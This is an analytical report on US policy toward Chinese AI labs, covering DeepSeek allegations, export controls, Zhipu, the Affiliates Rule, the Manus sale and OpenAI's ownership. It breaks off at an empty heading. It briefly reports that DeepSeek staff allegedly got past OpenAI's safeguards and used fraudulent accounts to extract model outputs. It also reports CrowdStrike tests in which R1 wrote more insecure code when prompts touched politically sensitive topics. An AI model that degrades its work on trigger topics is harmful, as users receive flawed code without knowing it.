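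The Jamestown Foundation presented these facts mainly as early signs of which Chinese labs would succeed, but the committee used similar facts to argue that DeepSeek's connections to the state were "significant". It noted that DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, and that Liang studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms. Both facts must be true of many people and companies that have nothing to do with the army.

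Evidence of control would be something like a private agreement that lets officials appoint directors, or a case in which DeepSeek acted against its own interests because the government told it to. The state investors who bought about 5 percent of DeepSeek in 2026 got almost no votes, so the public record points to influence through laws and licences, which every Chinese AI company faces.

### Help for the military

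The same State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond letting them download its open models. The official said that procurement records for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Chinese defence industry mention DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the records. China's foreign and commerce ministries did not reply to its questions.

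The count of 150 is hard to interpret without the documents. An army hospital that wants a server able to run DeepSeek's models would name DeepSeek in its tender, and the company might never hear of it. A contract that named DeepSeek as the supplier would be much stronger evidence. The official's remark about technology services implies that such contracts exist, but the official didn't identify one.

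In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, gave more detail in a letter to the Commerce Department (2026). Citing later work by the Jamestown Foundation and others, he wrote that the PLA had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models in hospitals and mobilisation planning, and that it was testing them for command and intelligence work. Police forces were reportedly building them into surveillance systems. This supports the claim that the military uses DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek helped, because the models are free to download.

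Moolenaar also conceded that when Nvidia, the American chip designer, worked with DeepSeek, "Nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor." He argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian technology towards military use, makes it impossible to tell commercial companies from military ones. If he is right, the United States has a reason to restrict every Chinese AI lab, largely regardless of what DeepSeek itself has done. Someone who thinks the two kinds of company can be told apart would want to see any contracts between DeepSeek and the Chinese military.

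### Restricted chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips" that the United States currently restricts. Its numbers came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips. Most of these could have been bought legally, because the United States tightened its rules in stages and Nvidia designed new chips to comply with each version.

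| Nvidia chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Could DeepSeek have bought it legally? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, before the controls of October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, before the United States banned its export to China in 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not for use in China without a licence |

Only the H100s would clearly suggest smuggling, and even those might not if DeepSeek rented them. Reuters explained in June 2025 that Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips over the internet in data centres outside China, unless the companies were on a US trade blacklist or the exporter knew they were helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

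Three sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed. That claim may have confused H100s with all three H-series chips, since SemiAnalysis's figures for the three add up to exactly 50,000. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek has also denied using illegally imported chips, according to another article by the Jamestown Foundation. Both companies have an obvious interest in saying so. The three sources are decent evidence that DeepSeek had some H100s, but their accounts don't establish how many.

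A court case in Singapore is weaker evidence than the committee suggested. The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Reuters reported that the charge was fraud and that the link to DeepSeek came from local media.

The committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), dropped the word "reportedly" and said that DeepSeek had acquired illicitly diverted chips through shell companies. Two months later, the State Department official said only that DeepSeek "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia and declined to say whether it had succeeded.

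The most specific allegation came in February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwells into China. In the Reuters article, which Arab News republished, the official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how DeepSeek got them or how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

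The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. This makes the claim hard for outsiders to test. If a model lacks such signs, DeepSeek may have removed them or may never have used the chips. An inspection of the data centre could settle the matter, but China is unlikely to allow one.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's famous cost figure of $5.576 million covers only the final training run for V3, a model it released in December 2024. Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explained to Congress that the run took 2,788,000 hours of chip time on H800s and that DeepSeek priced each hour at $2. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run lasted about 57 days.

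The $2 is a rental price, but DeepSeek didn't rent the chips. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the 2023 ban. The total is therefore an estimate of what someone else would have paid to repeat the run. It leaves out the purchase of the chips, salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

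Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American labs. After R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Sceptics then accused DeepSeek of hiding its true costs.

Outside analysts estimate those costs by multiplying the number of chips they think DeepSeek has by a price, then adding the cost of the servers around them. The common estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers works out at about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips SemiAnalysis thinks it has, which is a believable price. The chip count is much less reliable. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* credits DeepSeek with 50,000 H800s, five times as many as SemiAnalysis does. High-Flyer also shares computing equipment with DeepSeek,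 so some of the money may have gone on trading.

The V3 run used only about 3 percent of the estimated chips for two months, so a high total doesn't discredit the $5.6 million figure. Moolenaar's letter gives that figure some support by quoting internal Nvidia documents that praise DeepSeek for training V3 in 2.788 million GPU hours. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek use its chips efficiently, so they were well placed to notice an absurd claim, though they may have copied the number from DeepSeek's paper. The $5.6 million is probably about right for the run it describes, though it is far less than it takes to build a company like DeepSeek. The accusation that DeepSeek lied about its costs is the weakest part of the American case.

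### Copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and the committee concluded that DeepSeek had very likely broken this rule.

OpenAI wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning outputs, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

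In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Caixin Global (2026). These totals cover all three labs, so they don't show DeepSeek's share.

OpenAI and Anthropic can see their own account records, so they know far more about this than any outsider. They also compete with DeepSeek and would benefit from restrictions on it. The committee kept OpenAI's letter on file and published only extracts, which describe what the company found but not how it linked the accounts to DeepSeek. Similar phrasing is weak evidence by itself, because the internet contains a lot of text written by OpenAI's models and any lab could train on it by accident.

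Some independent researchers also think distillation is likely. The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) bases this conclusion on the incentives and the easy availability of the methods, without direct proof. Beijing has dismissed the accusations.

Two American labs have separately reported the same behaviour, and DeepSeek had strong reasons to do it, so it seems likely that DeepSeek distilled American models to some extent. Nobody has shown how much this helped. Using those models to grade answers and extracting their reasoning could have saved DeepSeek months of work on R1, but would not explain how it trained V3 so efficiently. The committee called the practice stealing, but the clause it quoted comes from a contract, and a breach of contract is not necessarily theft. American courts have yet to settle who owns a model's outputs.

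### Opposite conclusions about export controls

DeepSeek's success persuaded some people that American chip controls had failed and others that the controls were working but let some chips through. The first group accepted the $5.6 million figure. They reasoned that if a Chinese lab could come close to the best American models with 2,048 second-rate chips, keeping the best chips out of China achieved little. The National Security Data and Policy Institute warned that the controls could push rivals to innovate in ways that erode America's advantage.

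The second group emphasised the smuggling claims. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how badly Chinese companies lacked domestic chips. On this view, the government should enforce the controls better, and the committee asked for that and a ban on the H20. Allen took a position between the two groups. He saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China but rejected the idea that advanced AI no longer needs huge numbers of the best chips.

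Neither the low cost nor the smuggling settles the argument over the chip controls. A lab short of chips will work hard to use them efficiently, so DeepSeek's efficiency could be a result of the controls. If tens of thousands of chips did leak, that is also evidence that the controls failed.

V3 is a particularly poor test of US export controls, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had sold to China legally. It shows that the 2022 rules had a large gap, which Washington closed a year later, but it provides little evidence about the rules that followed.

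American chip controls probably slowed DeepSeek down, and the important question is by how much. Liang said in 2024 that chips, not money, were his main problem, and he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. In 2026 DeepSeek judged its own best model to be several months behind the American leaders.

That doesn't prove the export controls were worth having. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from catching up. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei chips. A supporter of the controls could say DeepSeek was having to make do with worse chips, but Huang could answer that Nvidia's lost sales were paying for Huawei's progress.

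### Bans and the unpublished blacklisting

The US government has banned DeepSeek from its own computers but has not blacklisted the company. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek's AI from their devices, with exceptions for research and some security work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to do the same. It issued the order in late July 2026 but did not make it public until 19 October, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

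The DHS order covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models, and it requires federal contractors to keep DeepSeek out of their systems, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The department's main concern was that sensitive data could reach servers in China. That risk is a good reason to ban the chatbot but not copies of the open models, which anyone can run on their own computers without sending data to DeepSeek.

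A separate argument against the copies rests on tests, cited in Moolenaar's letter, in which the security firm CrowdStrike ran R1 on its own machine. When prompts mentioned topics that the Communist Party probably considers sensitive, R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not work out why. The increase may be an accidental side effect of training a model to avoid those topics, but a government would have good reason to avoid such code either way.

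The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and told Washington to revoke it. The ministry also urged the United States to use the AI dialogue that the two countries' leaders had agreed to set up a month earlier.

Blacklisting would hurt DeepSeek more. In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply firms on the list, and the government usually refuses it. Being listed would also end DeepSeek's legal access to restricted chips in foreign data centres. But the Commerce Department never published the listing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). More than 100 other companies were in the same position in June 2026. Sources told Reuters that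 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese firms for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

The delay is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Officials who had presumably seen classified material thought DeepSeek belonged on the list, which is some reason to take the military and smuggling claims seriously. But they have not published their reasons, and DeepSeek has had no chance to answer them.

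The Commerce Department had not announced a listing by late October 2026. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, warned in July that the government might impose financial sanctions on Chinese developers of open models to deter distillation. American companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek's models, though Steptoe expects the DHS order to discourage companies that want federal contracts from using them.

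## Zhipu and export rules that depend on who owns a company

Zhipu is an AI lab in Beijing that grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. On 16 January 2025 the United States put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, a blacklist that so far does not include DeepSeek. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later. Its lawyers, Linklaters (2026), called this the first share offering by a large AI model developer anywhere. Zhipu had to publish a prospectus, so outsiders can now check some of their earlier guesses about the company.

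American export restrictions used to apply only to the organisations named on the list. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. The government suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China, and it was still suspended in late November 2026.

### How the Entity List works

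The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started the Entity List in 1997 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its purpose has since widened to almost any threat to national security or foreign policy. The licence requirement covers American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products made with American technology. The list doesn't stop anyone from buying a listed organisation's products or shares.

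BIS explains in the Federal Register (2025) that the interdepartmental committee that decides on listings needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

A listing therefore shows that most of the departments were suspicious of a company, not that a court found it guilty. American officials alleged that Zhipu was working with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*. A prospectus is a poor way to check that claim but a much better way to check who controls Zhipu, because it describes a company's shareholders and accounts rather than what its customers do with its models.

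### What Zhipu's prospectus disclosed

Zhipu's founders control the company through an agreement to vote together. Their group of five people and three entities held about 33 percent of the shares before the listing and 30.2 percent after it. Hong Kong's exchange treats anyone with 30 percent of the votes as a controlling shareholder, so the group only just qualified. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, so the founders can block one alone if at least a tenth of the shares go unvoted. They can't pass such a decision alone, and they would lose an ordinary vote if all the other shareholders opposed them.

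No state body appears among the controlling shareholders, but some of Zhipu's money came from the state. Funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in early 2025, within about ten weeks of the American blacklisting. Webull, a share-trading platform, lists "state-owned capital" alongside industrial companies and venture capital firms among the backers who supplied over 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds. Webull doesn't give the state's total stake, and the label could refer to anything from a city fund with 1 percent to a ministry with 20 percent.

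The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents the listing as a milestone for the city. Most cities would celebrate a successful local company, so this is hardly evidence that officials run it.

The accounts show a company that spends far more than it earns.

| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57 | 125 | 312 | 191 |
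| Research and development | 84 | 529 | 2,195 | 1,595 |
| Net loss | 144 | 788 | 2,958 | 2,358 |

Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives the figures in the last column as $27.3 million of revenue and a loss of $329 million. About 430 million yuan of that loss came from an accounting adjustment to the value of investors' shares. Even so, Zhipu was using up about 327 million yuan of cash a month. It estimated that its cash, short-term investments and bank credit would last 27 months at that rate, or 39 months with the proceeds from the listing.

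That estimate assumed no large increase in staff or equipment. By June 2026 Zhipu wanted another 15 billion yuan from a second listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). That would cover nearly four years of spending at the old rate, so the company probably expected to spend much faster.

Linklaters describes general AI as Zhipu's "ultimate goal". As Zhipu's law firm, Linklaters is not an independent source on the company's aims, but Zhipu's accounts give the claim some support. The company spent seven times its revenue on research in 2024, and China Daily (2026) reports that it planned to use 70 percent of its listing proceeds for research and development. However, any firm trying to keep up in the market for AI models would have to spend heavily on research.

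Zhipu's sales look much more ordinary than its ambitions. In the first half of 2025, about 85 percent of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, and its five largest customers supplied 40 percent of the total. Unlike DeepSeek, which had hardly tried to earn money by then, Zhipu was already selling AI to large organisations, including public bodies, while it pursued its longer-term goal.

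Zhipu kept growing after it was blacklisted. In the first half of 2025, just after the blacklisting took effect, its revenue was more than four times the figure a year earlier, and its research spending rose by 86 percent. But the accounts can't show what Zhipu would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. Some of the extra research spending may even have resulted from the blacklisting, if the company had to pay more for computing power or make do with worse chips. Zhipu also lost legal access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, while DeepSeek still has it.

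MiniMax, one of the labs that Anthropic accused of copying its models, went public in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. Its prospectus describes a different kind of business, which made more than 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, largely from consumer apps. MiniMax's founder controls the company through shares that carry extra votes, whereas Zhipu's founders rely on their voting agreement. MiniMax was not on the Entity List when it went public.

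### The Affiliates Rule step by step

Before September 2025, BIS applied the Entity List's restrictions to a listed company and to any branch that was legally part of it. A legally separate subsidiary was not covered unless BIS listed it too, which is why BIS listed nine Zhipu subsidiaries separately. Zhipu could then have set up another subsidiary, and a supplier could have sold to it without a licence unless the supplier knew that the goods were ultimately for Zhipu.

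Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter works out whether a foreign customer is restricted as follows:

1. Find every listed organisation that owns part of the customer, directly or through other companies.
2. Add their stakes together. If the total is 50 percent or more, the rule covers the customer.
3. Treat a covered company as if it were on the list itself when checking the companies that it owns.
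4. If the listed owners face different restrictions, apply the strictest, even if the owner that brings them has the smaller stake.

The rule also extends two other American blacklists in this way, one of military buyers and part of the Treasury's sanctions list.

Suppose one listed company owns 30 percent of a data-centre firm and another owns 25 percent. The rule covers the firm because it counts the stakes of listed owners "individually or in the aggregate", and together these come to 55 percent. In BIS's example in the Federal Register, a firm is covered when two listed owners hold 35 and 15 percent, which add up to exactly 50.

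Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a lab. The listed company effectively owns only 25 percent of the lab (50% × 50%), but the rule covers the lab because the holding company is itself covered and its whole 50 percent stake counts. BIS gives the same example, in which Company D is covered because a covered company owns half of it. With a third 50 percent link, effective ownership would fall to 12.5 percent and the rule would still apply.

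This test can rank companies in the opposite order from effective ownership, as the table shows.

| What the listed company owns | Effective ownership of the lab, percent | Does the rule cover the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of a firm that owns 50 percent of the lab | 25 | Yes |
| 50 percent of a firm that owns all of the lab | 50 | Yes |
| 49 percent of a firm that owns all of the lab | 49 | No |
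| 49 percent of the lab, and half the seats on its board | 49 | No, but the exporter should investigate |

Testing each link separately makes sense if the aim is to stop goods from passing between companies. A company that owns half of another can usually get its cooperation, and the second company can usually do the same with any company it half owns. Effective ownership better measures who receives the profits, but that matters less when the government is trying to keep chips from reaching a blacklisted lab.

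The rule extends restrictions from a listed company to companies it owns, but not to its shareholders. Meituan, a food-delivery company that owned about 4 percent of Zhipu before the listing, therefore does not become restricted through its shareholding. American companies are also exempt, even if a listed organisation owns them outright, but they still need a licence to export to that owner.

### When the exporter cannot find the owners

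If an exporter knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, it has to stop the sale. BIS calls this situation Red Flag 29. To go ahead, the exporter must establish the percentage, obtain a licence or qualify for one of the few exceptions in the rules. A licence application has to name the listed owners, describe the exporter's enquiries and explain why those enquiries failed.

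An exporter that doesn't know a listed organisation is involved doesn't have to stop, but it takes a risk. BIS enforces the rule through strict liability, so an exporter can break it without knowing. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* points out that ignorance may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence. An exporter that knows listed organisations own less than half of a company may go ahead, though BIS advises caution.

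An exporter checking a Chinese customer can start with the company registry, but the registry doesn't show secret holdings. An honest exporter could correctly trace 40 percent of the customer's shares to a listed company and still break the rule because an associate secretly holds another 10 percent on that company's behalf.

### The suspension and its extension

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. A month later the United States and China agreed a trade truce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. In exchange, China suspended its restrictions on exporting rare earths, which are metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*.

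The rule did not return on schedule. On 24 September 2026 Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS published the extension on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension. For the six weeks in between, exporters had to prepare for the rule while expecting the suspension to be extended.

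The extension runs through 10 January 2027 and leaves the rule's wording unchanged. Without further action, the restrictions would return the next day. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the delay and did not consider the public comments on the rule. The law firm also tells exporters that Red Flag 29 still applies during the suspension, which seems to conflict with its own statement that the suspension covers the part of the regulations containing Red Flag 29. Exporters would still be wise to ask about a customer's owners, since sending goods to a listed company through an intermediary was illegal before the rule and still is.

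In September 2025 BIS said the old approach was not sufficient to protect national security. Six weeks later the government suspended the new rule and returned to the old approach in exchange for rare earths. It may have judged that the rare earths mattered more, which would be a defensible choice, but the suspension is not evidence that the rule was unnecessary or unworkable.

### American investment and the Manus sale

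A separate US Treasury regulation, which took effect in January 2025 under an executive order, bans Americans from investing in some Chinese developers of advanced AI and requires them to report other deals. This regulation also has an ownership threshold. A company counts as Chinese if it is based or incorporated in China, or if Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power on its board.

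In July 2026 the investment rules allowed an American fund to buy shares in Zhipu, even though the export rules barred an American chipmaker from selling it a chip without a licence. In December 2025 Zhipu, legally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, had announced that its new shares could not be offered to "United States persons" as the Treasury regulation defines them. In July 2026 it offered shares to large American institutions, probably because the regulation makes an exception for publicly traded securities.

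Manus, a company that makes AI agents, tried to leave China altogether. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it for more than $2 billion.

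China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move to Singapore as a way to bypass the American investment limits. That is doubtful, at least for Benchmark's investment, which came before the move. Moving would also not have exempted Manus if Chinese citizens still owned half the company. Whether the limits ever applied to Manus depends on who owned it in May 2025 and whether its product was a kind of AI that the regulation restricts. The move would have mattered more to a later buyer such as Meta, which could take over a company with no Chinese offices and, after the purchase, no Chinese owners.

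Founders and investors called this approach "Singapore-washing" and hoped it would keep both governments away (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). But several Chinese regulators began examining the sale in January 2026, and in March the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). On 27 April, China's economic planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

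Someone briefed on the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to undo, and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit with Donald Trump. But on 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It would delete data that certain users had created since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Even the state-run China Daily called the reversal rare, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

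At the time of the order, Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and an American owner. Tracing its shares would have revealed no link to China. Beijing could still undo the sale because it had power over two of the founders and claimed a say over technology first developed in China.

### Is 50 percent the right test?

Supporters of an ownership threshold argue that a list of names is easy to dodge, because setting up a company takes days, while adding one to the Entity List takes a committee vote and a published rule. A threshold covers a listed company's new subsidiaries from the day they open. Exporters can also apply it by adding up ownership stakes instead of making a judgement. BIS chose 50 percent partly because the Treasury has long used the same figure for its sanctions, and many exporters already check their customers against that standard.

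A listed company can respond by cutting its stake in another company to 49 percent. BIS can partly address this by listing the other company by name, and it warns exporters that a large minority stake is a warning sign. It also asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more evasion, but it would also catch more companies that listed investors don't influence, and investors could still keep their stakes just below it.

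Selling shares to get under the ownership threshold is also less of a loophole than it looks if the buyer is independent, because the listed company would give up half the profits and gain a partner who could object to breaking American law. The serious problem is a buyer who secretly acts for the listed company. A lower threshold would not solve that, because such a buyer could hold a stake of any size.

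The second complaint is about the work of complying. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* describes "eye-popping obligations" to investigate customers' ownership. BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications a year across the whole economy. At its standard estimate of 29.4 minutes each, these would take about 120 hours in total.

However, that figure excludes most of the work. An exporter with 2,000 foreign customers might have to check who owns every one of them, even if it turns out to need only one licence. BIS concedes that checking ownership may take longer than screening names, especially when the listed owner is privately held, and that the government's own screening list would no longer be complete. It replies that exporters should already be doing these checks because of the Treasury's sanctions, and can buy databases that help. That is a fair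 answer for a bank or a large chipmaker, but a weaker one for a small manufacturer that sells nothing a military would want. A rule that applied only to advanced chips and similar goods would spare such firms most of the burden.

The government could also make the work easier by publishing a list of the covered companies it knows about, which BIS says it may do in some cases. The government would know more than most exporters, but exporters might then stop looking for companies that aren't on the list.

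The strongest objection is that the rule measures ownership and ignores control, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. If Washington had listed Zhipu's founders instead of the company, the rule would not have covered Zhipu, because they own only 30 percent, even though Hong Kong's exchange treats them as its controlling shareholders. Conversely, the rule would cover a company if listed investors owned 60 percent of it, even if they had no votes and could not direct its shipments.

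State influence is even harder to capture. State investors own about 5 percent of DeepSeek, so the rule would not apply to DeepSeek through them even if Washington listed them all. Beijing also forced the reversal of Manus's sale without needing any shares in the company, and no ownership threshold, however low, would capture that kind of power.

BIS could add a test of control, as the Treasury's investment rules partly do by counting votes and board power as well as shares. That test would cover founders with special shares and general partners who vote other people's stakes. But exporters would have to find voting agreements that companies rarely publish, and they would be strictly liable for missing one. It seems more reasonable to keep the simple threshold for exporters and leave questions of control to the government, which can demand documents and use intelligence. The government would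 then have to act one company at a time, though, and in DeepSeek's case it approved a listing and never published it.

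## OpenAI: what is known of a company that has not listed

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. It sent a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026 and won't list before 2027.

Outsiders know a lot about who controls OpenAI. A charity appoints its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, published the terms on which they let the company restructure. Outsiders know less about who owns the shares, and no published audit supports the revenue figures reported in the press.

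### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, as a nonprofit without shares, so nobody had a right to its profits and its directors answered to no shareholders. Anyone could check this in the certificate, which OpenAI also filed when it registered as a charity in California.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. Investors and employees could profit from it, but only up to a cap. OpenAI announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

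OpenAI described this arrangement publicly but never disclosed the caps for later investors or the size of the nonprofit's ordinary stake. The best figure for the stake, about 2 percent, came from press reports in 2023, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy lawyers.

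In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and worked on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

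The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC.

| Period | Who could profit | Who chose the directors | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | Nobody | The nonprofit's board | Certificate of incorporation |
| 2019 to October 2025 | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI's announcements and press reports |
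| Since October 2025 | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The Foundation, though other shareholders can help remove directors | New certificate and agreements with two attorneys general |

The new company's 30-page certificate allows it to issue up to about 23.4 billion shares, according to Donovan in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The certificate sets out the rights of each class of share but does not list the owners.

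### Who owns how much

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion and calculated its percentage as if all holdings convertible into shares had already been converted. Competition authorities have also examined this stake.

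The two companies' figures agree, since $130 billion for the Foundation's 26 percent and $135 billion for Microsoft's 27 percent both imply a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. But the companies had just negotiated the deal together, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024 and announced another $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money.

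OpenAI has not published its shareholders' stakes after that round, but one can estimate them. The existing shares were worth $730 billion ($852 billion minus $122 billion), so the new investors would get 14.3 percent of the company and each existing stake would shrink by 14.3 percent of its previous size.

However, the $122 billion was "committed capital", some of it conditional. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of this depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The last column below excludes that $35 billion. Both estimates assume that OpenAI issued no other shares after October. This is unlikely because OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, so the older stakes are probably a little smaller than shown.

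| Share of OpenAI, percent | October 2025 | After the full $122 billion | Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 | 22.3 | 23.2 |
| Microsoft, before any new purchase | 27 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| Employees and other earlier investors | 47 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| New shares sold in March 2026 | 0 | 14.3 | 10.6 |

Microsoft also invested in the March round, so its stake fell by less than the table suggests, but OpenAI didn't disclose the amount. The Foundation's stake would be worth about $190 billion at the March price, which fits the September estimate of "close to $200 billion" in Not For Private Gain (2026).

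Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, promised $110 billion of the $122 billion. Two-thirds of the round came from Amazon, which sells OpenAI computing, and Nvidia, which sells it chips, so some of that money will return to them as sales. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, was among the investors who led the round with SoftBank.

SoftBank is listed, so outsiders can learn more about its stake than about most others. It expected to hold about $65 billion in OpenAI by October 2026, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). That figure is almost certainly what SoftBank paid, because the shares would be worth more at the March 2026 price. SoftBank invested $22.5 billion at the $300 billion valuation, and those shares would have been worth roughly $50 billion in March. The $30 billion from the March round would bring the total to about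 $80 billion, even without SoftBank's other purchases.

These investors can influence OpenAI without choosing its directors, by attaching conditions to their money that a table of votes would not show. SoftBank's $22.5 billion depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Amazon's condition now gives OpenAI a $35 billion incentive to list.

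### How the Foundation keeps control

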